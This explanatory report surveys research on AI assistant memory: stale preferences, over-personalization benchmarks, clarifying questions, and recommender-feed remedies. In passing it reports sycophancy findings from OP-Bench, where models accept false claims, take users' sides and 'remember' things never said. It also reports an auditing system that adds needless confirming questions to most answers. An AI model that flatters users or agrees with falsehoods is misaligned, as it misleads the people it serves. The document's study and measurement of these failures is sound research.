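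The researchers trace the error to attention, which determines how much each earlier part of a text contributes to the next word. When Qwen answered wrongly, the old values' share of the attention was 19.4 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly, after allowing for length.

A simplified mathematical model, in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of the attention, helps to explain why. Suppose the current value has a weight of 3 and each old value a weight of 2. With one old value, the chance of a correct answer is 3/5, or 60%. With four old values, it is 3/11, or 27%, even though the current value still has more weight than any other. Omar's meat orders similarly outnumbered his vegetarian ones.

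Experiments support a causal role for attention. When the researchers shifted attention from old values to the current one, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 42% to 89% and Mistral-7B's from 5% to 81%. A cruder version of the method barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. Both versions require knowing in advance which value is current, so they are more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical fix. Repeating the current value before the question worked better for some models, including Mistral-7B.

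Mentioning an old preference can also lead a model to use it again. When a dialogue mentioned an earlier preference again shortly before the question, Qwen answered with an old value at least three-quarters of the time. Some of those mentions could have been read as a renewed preference. When the dialogue made clear that the preference was in the past, the rate fell to 25.5%, so a remark like "I used to love yoghurt" could still mislead such a model.

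Stronger models handle simple updates much better. When the current value came after 256 earlier ones, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. In scenarios about purchasing and scheduling, four reasoning models chose the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. Long logs of dependent operations were harder. GPT-5.6 Sol tracked the final state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40, though nine of Opus's failures were answers that hit a length limit. Both were right every time when they were given the final state directly. Guo and colleagues constructed all of these dialogues and logs, and say that the results don't estimate how often deployed assistants fail.

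### When one fact changes, which others should?

Suppose an assistant has stored that Ruth lives in Leeds. Because of that, it has stored that she takes the 7.40 train to work, and because of the train, it has planned a 6.15 alarm. It has also stored that she grew up in Leeds and doesn't eat dairy. Now Ruth asks how to set up broadband in her new flat in Bristol.

Replacing "Leeds" with "Bristol" in one entry would leave the entries about the train and the alarm unchanged. Deleting every entry that mentions Leeds would wrongly remove those about her childhood. The assistant needs to know which memories depend on which others. AI researchers have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, when they built programs that recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason no longer held.

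Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to assistant memory. Their system would handle Ruth's move as follows:

1. A language model compares the new message with each stored memory and finds that it replaces "lives in Leeds", which the system marks as superseded.
2. The system follows the links from that memory. It marks the train, which the old address supported, as needing verification.
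3. It marks the alarm, which relied on the train, as valid only as history.
4. It leaves her childhood and her diet active, because nothing links them to her old address.

Ruth may have kept her job and found another train, so "needs verification" is a better label than "false". The system also keeps the old text, because she might ask next year what her address in Leeds was. PACMI answered 100% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 42% for a rival method that let a language model rewrite memories in place.

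The system answered three questions on each of 100 constructed cases and made 3 errors in total, while the best alternative made 29. But following the links from one memory to the next contributed little to this result. Without that step, the system made 11 errors, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.057). Most of the advantage came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact.

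The links could make little difference in this test. Each case had only six old memories, and the system could show the answering model five entries at a time, so the model nearly always saw the new fact anyway. An assistant with thousands of memories might benefit more from the links, but it would have to work them out from ordinary conversation, whereas the benchmark supplied them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is an unsolved problem.

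### When the memory is right and the answer is not

Updating every memory correctly still doesn't guarantee good advice, as CUPMem's results showed. Sun and He (2026) argue in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* that one reason is how systems check draft answers. Systems that do this usually compare the draft's claims with the evidence, but an answer can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. If someone who has moved from Seattle to Austin asks for weekend ideas, a draft might suggest ferry trips and mountain walks without claiming that the user lives in Seattle.

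In their tests, a checker based on GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption in 88% of drafts that answered a direct question about the change and in all drafts where the question itself contained the assumption. For open-ended requests, it found the assumption in only 38% of drafts.

The StateAuditor system therefore also works in the other direction, by listing what has changed about the user and checking whether the draft fits each current fact. In the newest version, a language model proposes each change, such as "Seattle to Austin", and cites two quotations from the user's history as support. Ordinary code then confirms that both quotations exist and that the one supporting the new fact is more recent. The system rewrites the draft if it relies on the old fact.

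On the 400 scenarios by Chao and colleagues, answers based on retrieval alone scored 39.5%. An earlier version of StateAuditor raised this to 68.6%, and the new version reached 73.6%. The 5.0-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.2, and much of it came from better advice on open-ended requests. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 69.2%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

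The evidence from other tests is weaker. On a second set of 120 questions about changing preferences, auditing raised accuracy from 31% to 46%, but a control without the proposed changes reached 42%. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, which also used invented users, the system produced no significant gain.

Checking also inconveniences users whose circumstances haven't changed. The full system rewrote 80% of answers in conversations with nothing to correct, mostly by adding a question to confirm a fact. The language models that judged these rewrites rated between 56% and 94% of them unnecessary. A version that repaired answers but never asked questions rewrote only 3% and still scored 72.3% on the main test. Sun and He recommend that version wherever needless questions would be a burden. It is somewhat less accurate at recognising changes that the user only implied, which is when a short question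 to Ruth would be most useful.

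## When does an assistant apply a remembered preference where it does not belong?

Someone at a market asks Claude Opus 5 what to order at a coffee counter. Its memory records that this person drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, but their wristband has just enough credit left for a cup from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 tells them to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

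*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports this answer from a test with invented users. The person still prefers hand-poured coffee, so the memory is current, but it doesn't help someone choosing what to buy at this counter with this much credit. Although the model didn't write a suitable answer, it could recognise one when the researchers gave it four ready-made replies, and picked the reply recommending the ordinary drip coffee.

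### How a memory takes over an answer

This kind of over-personalization can develop in three steps, which Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, examined separately.

The first is retrieval. A memory system looks for the stored facts closest to the request, so it can find a match even when nothing stored is relevant. One invented user in OP-Bench often talks about cooking and kitchen tools, then asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. For unrelated questions like this, the systems still retrieved many memories, most of them with little similarity to the question. A minimum similarity score would remove many of these, but it wouldn't help when a memory resembles the question and is still irrelevant. For example, another user plays basketball and asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover. The memory that the user plays basketball is close to the topic of sports injuries,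 but it doesn't affect what the friend should do.

The second step is attention. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. In one prompt, which is shown in full, the user asks for budgeting strategies "that anyone can adopt". Before the question come several pages of memories about adopting a child, painting and running, ending with a note that the response must not violate any of the user's preferences. Given that instruction, heavy attention to the memories is unsurprising.

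In the third step, the remembered preferences influence the answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a gift for a cat. Unrelated preferences in the prompt made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, and the answer shifted towards a party.

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, looked more closely at this last step. They asked open models to label each stored preference "apply" or "suppress", and calculated a score for each label:

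score = log(probability of "apply") − log(probability of "suppress")

A positive score means the model favours applying the preference. Suppose a preference that belongs in the answer scores +3 and one that doesn't scores −1. If the instructions also say that the model will have to write an answer, both scores might rise by 2, to +5 and +1. The model separates the two preferences just as well as before, but it now applies both. The researchers found this pattern even though they measured the scores before the model wrote any of the answer.

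The size of the effect varied. Some of the tests used *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether assistants leave out preferences that don't suit the recipient or the task. For example, if Ruth likes jokes in her chats, an assistant should still keep them out of her letter to the tax office. On these tasks, Ministral-3-8B correctly labelled 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to answer.

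Gemma-4-31B fits the explanation less neatly. It labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences correctly, yet when it answered without labelling them first, those preferences scored 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly they showed in the answer. When it had to label them before answering, it still got 90% right, and the score fell to 1.83. Most of the problem seems to come from answering without explicitly deciding whether a preference applies, and much less from deciding wrongly. However, when the model labelled first, the share of suitable preferences it labelled correctly fell from 88% to 64%.

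### Three kinds of over-personalization

OP-Bench contains 1,700 test items for 20 users, whose histories come from an existing set of long conversations. It divides over-personalization into three types:

- Irrelevance, where the answer brings in personal details that the question doesn't call for.
- Sycophancy, where the assistant agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. It may accept a false claim, take the user's side in a moral dispute or "remember" something the user never said.
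- Repetition, where the assistant gives nearly the same answer to different questions because it keeps returning to the same memories.

The researchers tested six language models without memory and with each of four memory systems. The simplest system, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations, while MemU and MemOS organise memories more elaborately. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means less over-personalization.

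| Test | No memory | RAG | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 100 | 78 | 48 | 38 | 43 |
| Misleadingly similar questions | 100 | 59 | 46 | 37 | 37 |
| False factual claims | 81 | 39 | 44 | 38 | 39 |
| One-sided moral claims | 83 | 43 | 51 | 48 | 44 |
| Invented memories | 68 | 27 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| Repetition | 72 | 63 | 56 | 54 | 55 |
| Overall | 83 | 56 | 46 | 40 | 42 |

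Adding memory lowered the overall scores of all six models, by 26.2% to 61.1%. The more elaborate systems generally did worse than plain retrieval.

These figures don't measure how often memory spoils an answer in ordinary use, because the benchmark's questions were chosen to show the problem. Reviewers compared answers written with and without memory, and kept a question only if the answer with memory seemed inappropriate. They kept 1,700 of the 4,289 questions that had passed automatic filtering. The large drop therefore comes partly from how the questions were chosen, but the comparison between memory systems is still informative. Mem0's result needs more caution, because the researchers may not have had it working properly. In a separate test of recall, it answered only about 6% of questions correctly, compared with 49% for RAG.

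Memory doesn't cause every error either. Gemini-2.5-flash scored only 26 on invented memories when it had no memory. A model asked "Do you remember when I told you I studied abroad in Germany?" may agree simply because agreeing is polite.

Hu and colleagues also report that memory made the models' language more agreeable. In the sycophancy tests, answers with memory contained more words such as "really", "might" and "especially", while the others used more neutral and factual language. This evidence comes from word clouds, and "might" can express honest doubt as easily as deference. The prompt for answers with memory also told the model to act as the user's friend and be "personalized and engaging". The lower scores for false claims are better evidence of sycophancy than the word choice.

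### Working out what the user means

OP-Bench concentrates on cases where memory hinders the assistant. RPEval, a benchmark by Feng, Gan and colleagues, also includes cases where memory helps. It pairs everyday requests with stored preferences and labels each pair "ignore" if the preference is irrelevant, "support" if the answer should combine it with general suggestions, or "dominate" if the answer should follow it. GPT-4.1 generated the requests, then preferences to fit each label. The full set has 8,255 examples, and people checked the 953 used for testing.

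The researchers call the skill they are testing "rational personalization". They start from the idea that people leave a lot unsaid and expect the listener to fill it in. A good assistant therefore considers how the user would have phrased the request if she had wanted the preference applied:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

One of their examples is a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help with sleep. Suppose that, from memory alone, there is a 70% chance that the user wants strong rhythms and a 30% chance that they want something calm. People who want strong rhythms rarely ask for help sleeping, so suppose the chance of this request is 5% if the user wants strong rhythms and 60% if they want something calm. After the request, the chance that the user wants strong rhythms is (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6)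 = 0.035/0.215, or about 16%. An assistant that considered only the user's usual taste would wrongly choose strong rhythms.

When the right label was "ignore", people chose it 86% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so 6% of the time, GPT-5 12%, GPT-4.1 28% and DeepSeek-V3 38%. When a request came with several preferences, people labelled every one correctly 73% of the time, but no model did so more than 6% of the time. All the models were told to judge whether each memory applied.

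The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The scores for single preferences don't really support this, since the smallest model did worst. GPT-5 did trail GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but three large models are too few to establish a trend.

The researchers studied 200 failed interactions, half from RPEval and half from a commercial assistant, and then had GPT-4.1 score models' answers for five types of error. Two were very common. In one, the assistant offered only suggestions that matched the preference when general ones would also have been suitable. The researchers call this a "filter bubble", a narrower meaning than any discussed earlier. In the other, the assistant gave both kinds of suggestion when the user needed only one. Ignoring a relevant preference was rare. The other two types were impractical advice, such as energetic music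 for sleeping, and needless repetition, such as restating the user's preferences.

Newer models still make this mistake. Lu and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and request, but the circumstances differ, so the preference should guide only one answer. At the coffee counter, for example, the wristband has plenty of credit in one situation and very little in the other.

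When the models chose from four replies, they handled both halves correctly in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they did so in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and in 71.0% to 92.0% they used the preference in both halves.

The scoring for written answers is strict and counts even implicit reliance on a preference as using it. The researchers also left out pairs in which the model hedged, for example by recommending one thing if the user was alone and another if they had company. The figures therefore describe only answers in which the models did not hedge, although hedging can be a sensible way to deal with doubt.

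### When the assistant remembers and does nothing

Suppose Omar asks an assistant to polish an email that mentions his peanut allergy. Weeks later, he asks it to recommend a Thai dish, and it suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts. Yet if he asked whether he had any allergies, it would answer correctly.

This example comes from *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026), which tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users. The paper counts medical facts as preferences. Each preference had two tests. One asked about it directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other gave the assistant a task that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, but didn't mention the preference. An assistant passed the second test if its answer took better account of the preference than the same model's answer without memory.

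GPT-4o recalled 99% of the preferences that users stated outright, but acted on only 38% of those. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best system in the test, acted on about two-thirds. Adding the memory system Mem0 to GPT-4o-mini raised its rate from 16.3% to 54.6%.

Assistants were least likely to act on health and medical preferences. They were next least likely to act on preferences about therapy and emotions, although they recalled these better than any other kind. The researchers suggest that it takes more reasoning to connect a pollen allergy to the choice of a picnic site than to connect a favourite cuisine to the choice of a restaurant.

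They then took 722 cases in which the Mem0 system had recalled a preference but not acted on it, and gave the model progressively more help. In 31% of cases, it succeeded once it had the original conversation, so retrieval had been the problem. In 53%, it succeeded only when the researchers stated the preference outright, which means it had failed to pick the preference out of the conversation. In the remaining 16%, it didn't act on the preference even then.

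The tests presented preferences differently, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that assistants overuse them. PairPref put the preference in a short list in the prompt, while *Know It, Act on It* put it somewhere in a long history, often as a passing remark. A model may overuse a preference listed in its prompt and still miss one that it has to find or infer.

An assistant that retrieves memories by their similarity to a request can bring up irrelevant ones and miss relevant ones. When a user who plays basketball asks about a friend's sports injury, the assistant may retrieve memories about the user's own basketball playing, which the question doesn't call for. When a user asks for a Thai dish, the assistant may miss a peanut allergy mentioned in an email because the email doesn't resemble the request.

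The test probably overstates some of the failures. If a model without memory happened to choose a dish without peanuts, a system that remembered the allergy might not be able to improve on that choice. The preference was also meant to matter in every task, so an assistant could use every memory it found without lowering its score, whereas OP-Bench has the opposite bias.

### Why "use memory less" can't cure both

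In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, an assistant considers a stored preference each time, and the preference is relevant to 50 of them. The assistant uses it in 45 of those 50 and in 30 of the other 50. After an instruction to use memory less, these figures might fall to 35 and 10. Total errors drop from 35 to 25, but the assistant now omits a relevant preference 15 times instead of 5. If one of the extra omissions is a peanut allergy, the change has done more harm than good.

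An instruction like this makes the assistant less likely to use any memory, but no better at telling which memories belong. It can still help if the model distinguishes well between memories that belong and those that don't but tends to apply them all, as Jang and colleagues found. The instruction can't help Omar if the system never retrieved his allergy or never noticed it in his email.

Prompts meant to prevent this have had mixed results. Lu and colleagues told models that a preference can be true without being applicable. When Claude Opus 5 chose from the four replies, its misuse of preferences fell from 11.5% to 3.6%, but the instruction had less effect when models wrote their own answers. Feng, Gan and colleagues tested a reminder to judge whether memories apply, using failures collected from a commercial assistant. With the reminder, the model handled every preference correctly in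 13% of cases, down from 48% without it. They don't explain the drop, but drawing attention to the memories may have made the model more likely to use them.

### What people thought of answers based on their own memories

In all these tests, somebody other than the user decided whether a preference belonged. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study that asked the users themselves. Participants built a profile from their own ChatGPT history and recent life events. For questions they had really asked, they then compared an answer written with relevant memories to one written without them. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, either GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5. After removing unreliable responses, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people.

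| Instruction about memory | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use it where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use it whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The gaps in the first two rows are too small to show a clear preference. Even if all 821 judgements had gone into one of those rows, the standard error of its gap would be about 3 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. The gap of almost 15 points in the third row is better evidence that people dislike having their details worked in at every opportunity.

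The results also depended on which model wrote the answers. With the middle instruction, people preferred the answers with memory when the model was GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%) or Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%), but preferred those without memory when it was Gemini 3.1 Pro (60% to 31%).

The researchers chose pairs in which memory had changed the answer a lot, so the results don't represent typical questions. People's judgements were also inconsistent. When ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

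Automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than people did. On the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 acting as a judge and 81% for an existing reward model. Reward models score answers to predict which ones people will prefer, and developers use these scores to train assistants, so training on scores like these could teach an assistant to over-personalize.

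The researchers built a new reward model from the participants' judgements. It compares each pair on twelve features and combines them:

probability that the user prefers the answer with memory = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)))

Each x is the value of one feature, each w is the weight the model learns for it, and b is a constant. The model predicted the preferred answer 72.8% of the time for people whose judgements it had not learned from. GPT-5.2 was right 58.1% of the time, and always picking the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time.

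Three of the five largest weights concerned memory. People tended to prefer the answer with memory when the memories were relevant to the question and supported what the answer assumed about the person, and to reject it when it assumed too much. But the two largest weights were for having more headings and being longer. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in headings nearly doubled the odds that someone preferred the answer with memory, while the same increase in relevance raised the odds by about 47%. An assistant trained with this model might therefore learn to add headings before it learned to use memories appropriately. Nobody has yet trained an assistant this way, and the researchers name that as the next step.

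### When to ask

One participant in that study asked whether to watch "them" all at once or spread them over several evenings. The answer without memory covered various possibilities and asked what "them" meant. The answer with memory used a stored note about watching the Tom Holland Spider-Man films to guess what "them" meant, and suggested one film per evening. The participant slightly preferred the answer with memory.

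A guess like that is cheap to get wrong. Whether an assistant should ask first depends on the cost of a mistake, the cost of a question and the chance that the preference applies. Suppose Ruth, who no longer eats dairy, asks for a dinner menu without saying who will be eating. In this invented example, a wrong guess costs 10 units of trouble, a question costs 1 and her answer settles the matter. If p is the chance that the preference applies, following it has an expected cost of:

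(1 − p) × 10

At p = 0.95, the expected loss from following the preference is 0.5, so the assistant should go ahead. At p = 0.8 it is 2, so the assistant should ask. The two options have the same expected loss at p = 0.9, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.9.

The assistant can also ignore the preference without asking. Without this option, an assistant that applied the rule literally would ask Ruth about dairy when she wanted help with a spreadsheet. If wrongly ignoring the preference also carries a penalty of 10, ignoring it has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 10%.

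The range in which it should ask grows with the cost of a mistake:

| What the assistant is about to do | Cost of a mistake | Ignore the preference | Ask | Follow the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a recipe | 2 | Below 50% | Never | Above 50% |
| Plan a dinner party | 10 | Below 10% | 10% to 90% | Above 90% |
| Place a non-refundable order | 100 | Below 1% | 1% to 99% | Above 99% |

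Ruth can reject a recipe and ask for another, so the assistant can find out what she wants by suggesting one. A non-refundable order can't be undone, so the assistant should check with her before placing it, even if it is 95% sure what she wants.

The two kinds of mistake aren't always equally harmful. If Omar's assistant avoids peanuts unnecessarily, he misses a good pad thai, a harm of perhaps 2. If it wrongly ignores his allergy, the harm might be 1,000. With these values, the assistant should follow the preference without asking whenever p is above 50%, and ignore it only when p is below 0.1%. This is another reason a single instruction about how readily to use memory works badly.

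*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this kind of calculation into an assistant. Before acting, the system estimates how much the user's answer would improve the result, subtracts a penalty for asking and compares that with acting straight away. It also considers whether the user could correct the action afterwards. On ambiguous questions and household tasks, it achieved more than the alternatives while asking fewer questions. One alternative chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty, but an answer can do that without being useful. If the assistant would cook the same dinner whatever Ruth said, asking her wouldn't improve the result, however unsure it was of what she would say.

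The rule needs a realistic estimate of p, and a model that leans towards applying preferences may overestimate it. If p is really 70% but the assistant puts it at 95%, it won't ask about the dinner party, and its expected loss will be 3 instead of 1.

An answer doesn't always settle the matter, either. If there is a one in five chance that the assistant learns nothing from Ruth's reply, the threshold for the dinner party falls from 90% to 87.5%. Clarifying questions can also make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has unresolved problems, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people respond to such questions. Ruth might check a menu less carefully because the assistant had asked about dairy, and miss that the assistant had overlooked the butter.

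## Which remedies have been tested, and what did they achieve?

An assistant that isn't sure whether a memory applies can ask Ruth, but a feed picks hundreds of items a day and can't ask about each one. Designers have tried letting her state her wishes once and applying them many times, ranking for something other than engagement, showing her things her record doesn't support, and ignoring the record.

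### Asking before there is a record

When Ruth starts using a podcast app, it has no data about her, so it will usually suggest popular shows. If she subscribes to a few, they become the start of her record, whether or not they are what she wanted.

In *How Intention Informed Recommendations Modulate Choices*, Yang, Sobolev and colleagues (2019) tested asking users what they want before recommending podcasts. They asked 105 students in New York to choose up to eight topics they wanted to listen to. Half then saw podcasts ranked by popularity, and half saw them ranked by how well they matched the chosen topics. A podcast scored one point for each of its labels that the student had chosen, plus one if its main label was among them. For a student who chose health, nutrition and history, a podcast labelled health, nutrition and society, with health as its main label, would score 3.

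The students subscribed to up to ten podcasts and used an app for four weeks. In a second random split, some students saw only new episodes from their subscriptions on the app's home page, while others also saw episodes from five podcasts picked by collaborative filtering.

Among students who started with the matched list, the share of subscriptions that fitted their chosen topics was 72.1% higher at sign-up and 36.5% higher during the four weeks. The share of listening time spent on those topics was 24.9% higher. The effect shrank but lasted, although the ranking changed only what students saw on the first day. Total listening time did not differ detectably, so a company that tracked only hours would have concluded that asking made no difference.

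Asking alone had no detectable effect on satisfaction. The extra podcasts on the home page improved satisfaction among students who started from their own topics and reduced it among those who started from bestsellers. That makes sense if collaborative filtering extends whatever record it begins with. But each of the four groups had only about 25 students, and the result only just met the usual threshold for significance. The researchers also paid a bonus for using the app at least five days a week, so the study can't show whether asking would keep ordinary users coming back.

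A platform could instead try to infer Ruth's intentions from her behaviour, as many published "intent-aware" models claim to do. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested five of these models in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*. Each did worse than at least one simpler, older method that had been properly tuned. One model's training and test data overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users, which could inflate its score. Even a win on these tests would show only that a model predicts clicks well. Because of the inversion problem, that is not enough to show that it has found anyone's intentions.

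### Telling the feed what to change

What Ruth wants will change after she signs up. Threads, Meta's text-based social network, lets people write requests such as "more NBA news" or "less politics" at any time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, describe how the feature works. Suppose Ruth asks for more analysis of women's basketball but fewer posts that give away scores:

1. A language model splits the request into what to include and what to leave out.
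2. The system matches each part to labels from a fixed vocabulary that describes posts.
3. It builds a query for posts that have the labels she wants and lack the one she doesn't.
4. It repeats the query as new posts arrive, for up to seven days, and passes the results to the normal ranking system.

The time limit gives some protection against stale requests, since a user who asks for election news this week may be tired of it by next month.

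Meta uses an automated judge to decide whether a post fits a request. To test the judge, people checked 89 posts it had called relevant. They agreed about 84 (94%) and thought the other five partly relevant. The judge rated about 66% of the posts that the system delivered as relevant and 5% as irrelevant. In a randomized comparison, adding a step in which a language model reordered the candidates raised the relevant share to 68% and lowered the irrelevant share to 3%. However, this step was expensive to run and supplied far fewer posts (3,770, compared with 50,922 without it).

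A post can match a request without being what the person had in mind. Even the human raters agreed only 68% of the time about how well a post fitted.

People used Threads 4.2% to 8.6% more often in the week after making a request than in the week before, depending on whether they wrote a public request, copied someone else's or made a private one. There was no control group. If Ruth asks for cycling posts on the day the Tour de France begins, she would probably have opened Threads more often that week anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the next step is to randomly switch stored requests on or off and measure whether people get what they asked for. The system can find posts that fit a request, but we don't yet know whether making one gives people a better feed.

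### Buttons for saying no

Pressing "Not interested" takes less effort than writing a request. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, studied YouTube's buttons for the non-profit Mozilla, with 22,722 volunteers. When volunteers clicked a button that Mozilla had added to the page, it secretly pressed one of YouTube's own, according to *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). Mozilla randomly assigned which one. Without random assignment, the most annoyed people might have picked the strongest button and made it look weak.

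DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Dislike" and "Not interested" each prevented only 12%. In Mozilla's survey, 39.3% of people felt that the controls made no difference.

YouTube disputed the study. A spokeswoman, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, said that the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. She also said that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work.

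This dispute is partly about what pressing the button means. If Ruth rejects a video of a bicycle crash, she may dislike the channel, crashes or cycling in general. Mozilla measured how similar later recommendations were to the rejected video. A button that removed everything similar would do very well by that measure, but it might also remove the bicycle repair videos Ruth loves. Still, it is hard to believe that people who press "Not interested" want 88% of such videos to keep coming.

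Users have reported similar problems with TikTok's version of the button. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which uses automated accounts to test TikTok's controls, points out that an audit may detect a change that is still smaller than users expect. A button also works only after the feed has shown Ruth something she didn't want.

### Ranking by what people wish they wanted

A system could predict what Ruth would ideally like to see instead of waiting for her to object. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes a system built to do this.

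The researchers first showed 52 posts of news articles to 898 people and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one set of models to predict the first answer and another to predict the second, using people's inclinations to read other articles now or save them for later as inputs. The method therefore still extrapolates from how a person responds to content, but the second set of models is trained to infer the person's ideals from those responses.

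In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to 42 posts. The system then recommended one of ten other articles, chosen by a model of their actual preferences, by a model of their ideal preferences or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models selected different articles. Typically, the ideal-preference model selected an article of personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model selected one about a paternity scandal.

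| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay 19% more per month for the service based on ideal preferences. This suggests that a company might recover some of what it loses in clicks, but nobody had to pay, and the gap in willingness to return was small. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had chosen not to. On a real platform, Ruth would skip many of the finance articles and get no benefit from them.

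As in other surveys, the answers may partly reflect what sounds respectable. One article also can't show whether months of worthy recommendations would lead people to appreciate the service or stop opening it.

### A less extreme feed

Researchers can change the ranking target without predicting anyone's ideals. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment, led by William Brady and published in *Nature*, on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers recruited 2,000 American users for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election and randomly gave each one of three feeds:

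- One ranked posts by predicted engagement, in imitation of X and Meta.
- One showed the newest posts first.
- One lowered posts by people who post extremely often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. The researchers called this "diversified extremity".

"Diversified" here means that a few extreme users take up less of the feed, not that Ruth would see a wider range of subjects.

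The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. The diversified feed consistently contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than the engagement feed's users did, though the university's announcement doesn't include the size of the difference.

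Compared with the other two feeds, the engagement feed had no significant effect on how much participants posted, liked or shared. This is encouraging for a platform that worries about losing activity, but it also means that it would have been almost impossible to tell from the behavioural log that one feed was much angrier than another.

The diversified feed combined three changes, so we can't tell which one helped. Bluesky's users lean left, and an election is an unusual time to measure how people feel about political posts. The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves to imitate commercial ones, and a commercial feed with years of tuning might be more enjoyable, contain angrier posts, or both.

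This remedy also relies on someone other than the user to judge which posts are toxic or constructive. The Twitter audit avoided that by ranking posts by users' own answers, but this ranking showed people fewer posts from their political opponents.

### Showing what the record doesn't support

Asking Ruth what she wants won't help much if she doesn't know that she would like something. It also won't correct a record that her music service has shaped by its own choices, so the service has to explore.

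In the earlier example, Ruth would click 70% of folk songs, but the service drops folk because she clicks only five of the ten it tries. If it then gives folk one place on each page of ten songs, she will hear 50 folk songs over the next 50 pages and click about 35 of them. With the first test included, she will have clicked about 40 of 60, or 67%, so folk overtakes jazz (60%) and the service corrects its mistake.

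If the first estimate had been right and Ruth clicked only half of folk songs, giving those 50 places to folk would have lost about 5 clicks, because folk would have earned 25 and jazz 30. Exploration loses a few clicks when the existing estimate is correct and gains many when it is badly wrong, but a service can't tell in advance which case it is in.

Another method, calibration, is meant to match the mix of a list to the mix of a person's tastes, so that someone who likes jazz and some folk doesn't get only jazz. In the earlier example, 31% of Ruth's January clicks were on folk songs, so a calibrated page of ten songs would have about three folk songs. With her click rates of 60% for jazz and 40% for folk, that page would get 7 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 5.4 clicks, compared with 6 for an all-jazz page.

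A calibrated list can protect Ruth's lesser interests or slowly remove them, depending on how the service measures her tastes. If it recalculates the proportions each month from that month's clicks, folk's share falls from 31% to 23%, then 16%, then 12%. She clicks folk songs less often than jazz songs, so folk's share of the clicks is always smaller than its share of the page, and its share of the next page shrinks to match. Calibrating to click rates avoids this because it corrects for how many songs of each genre she was shown. Folk would then get 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40% of the page, every month.

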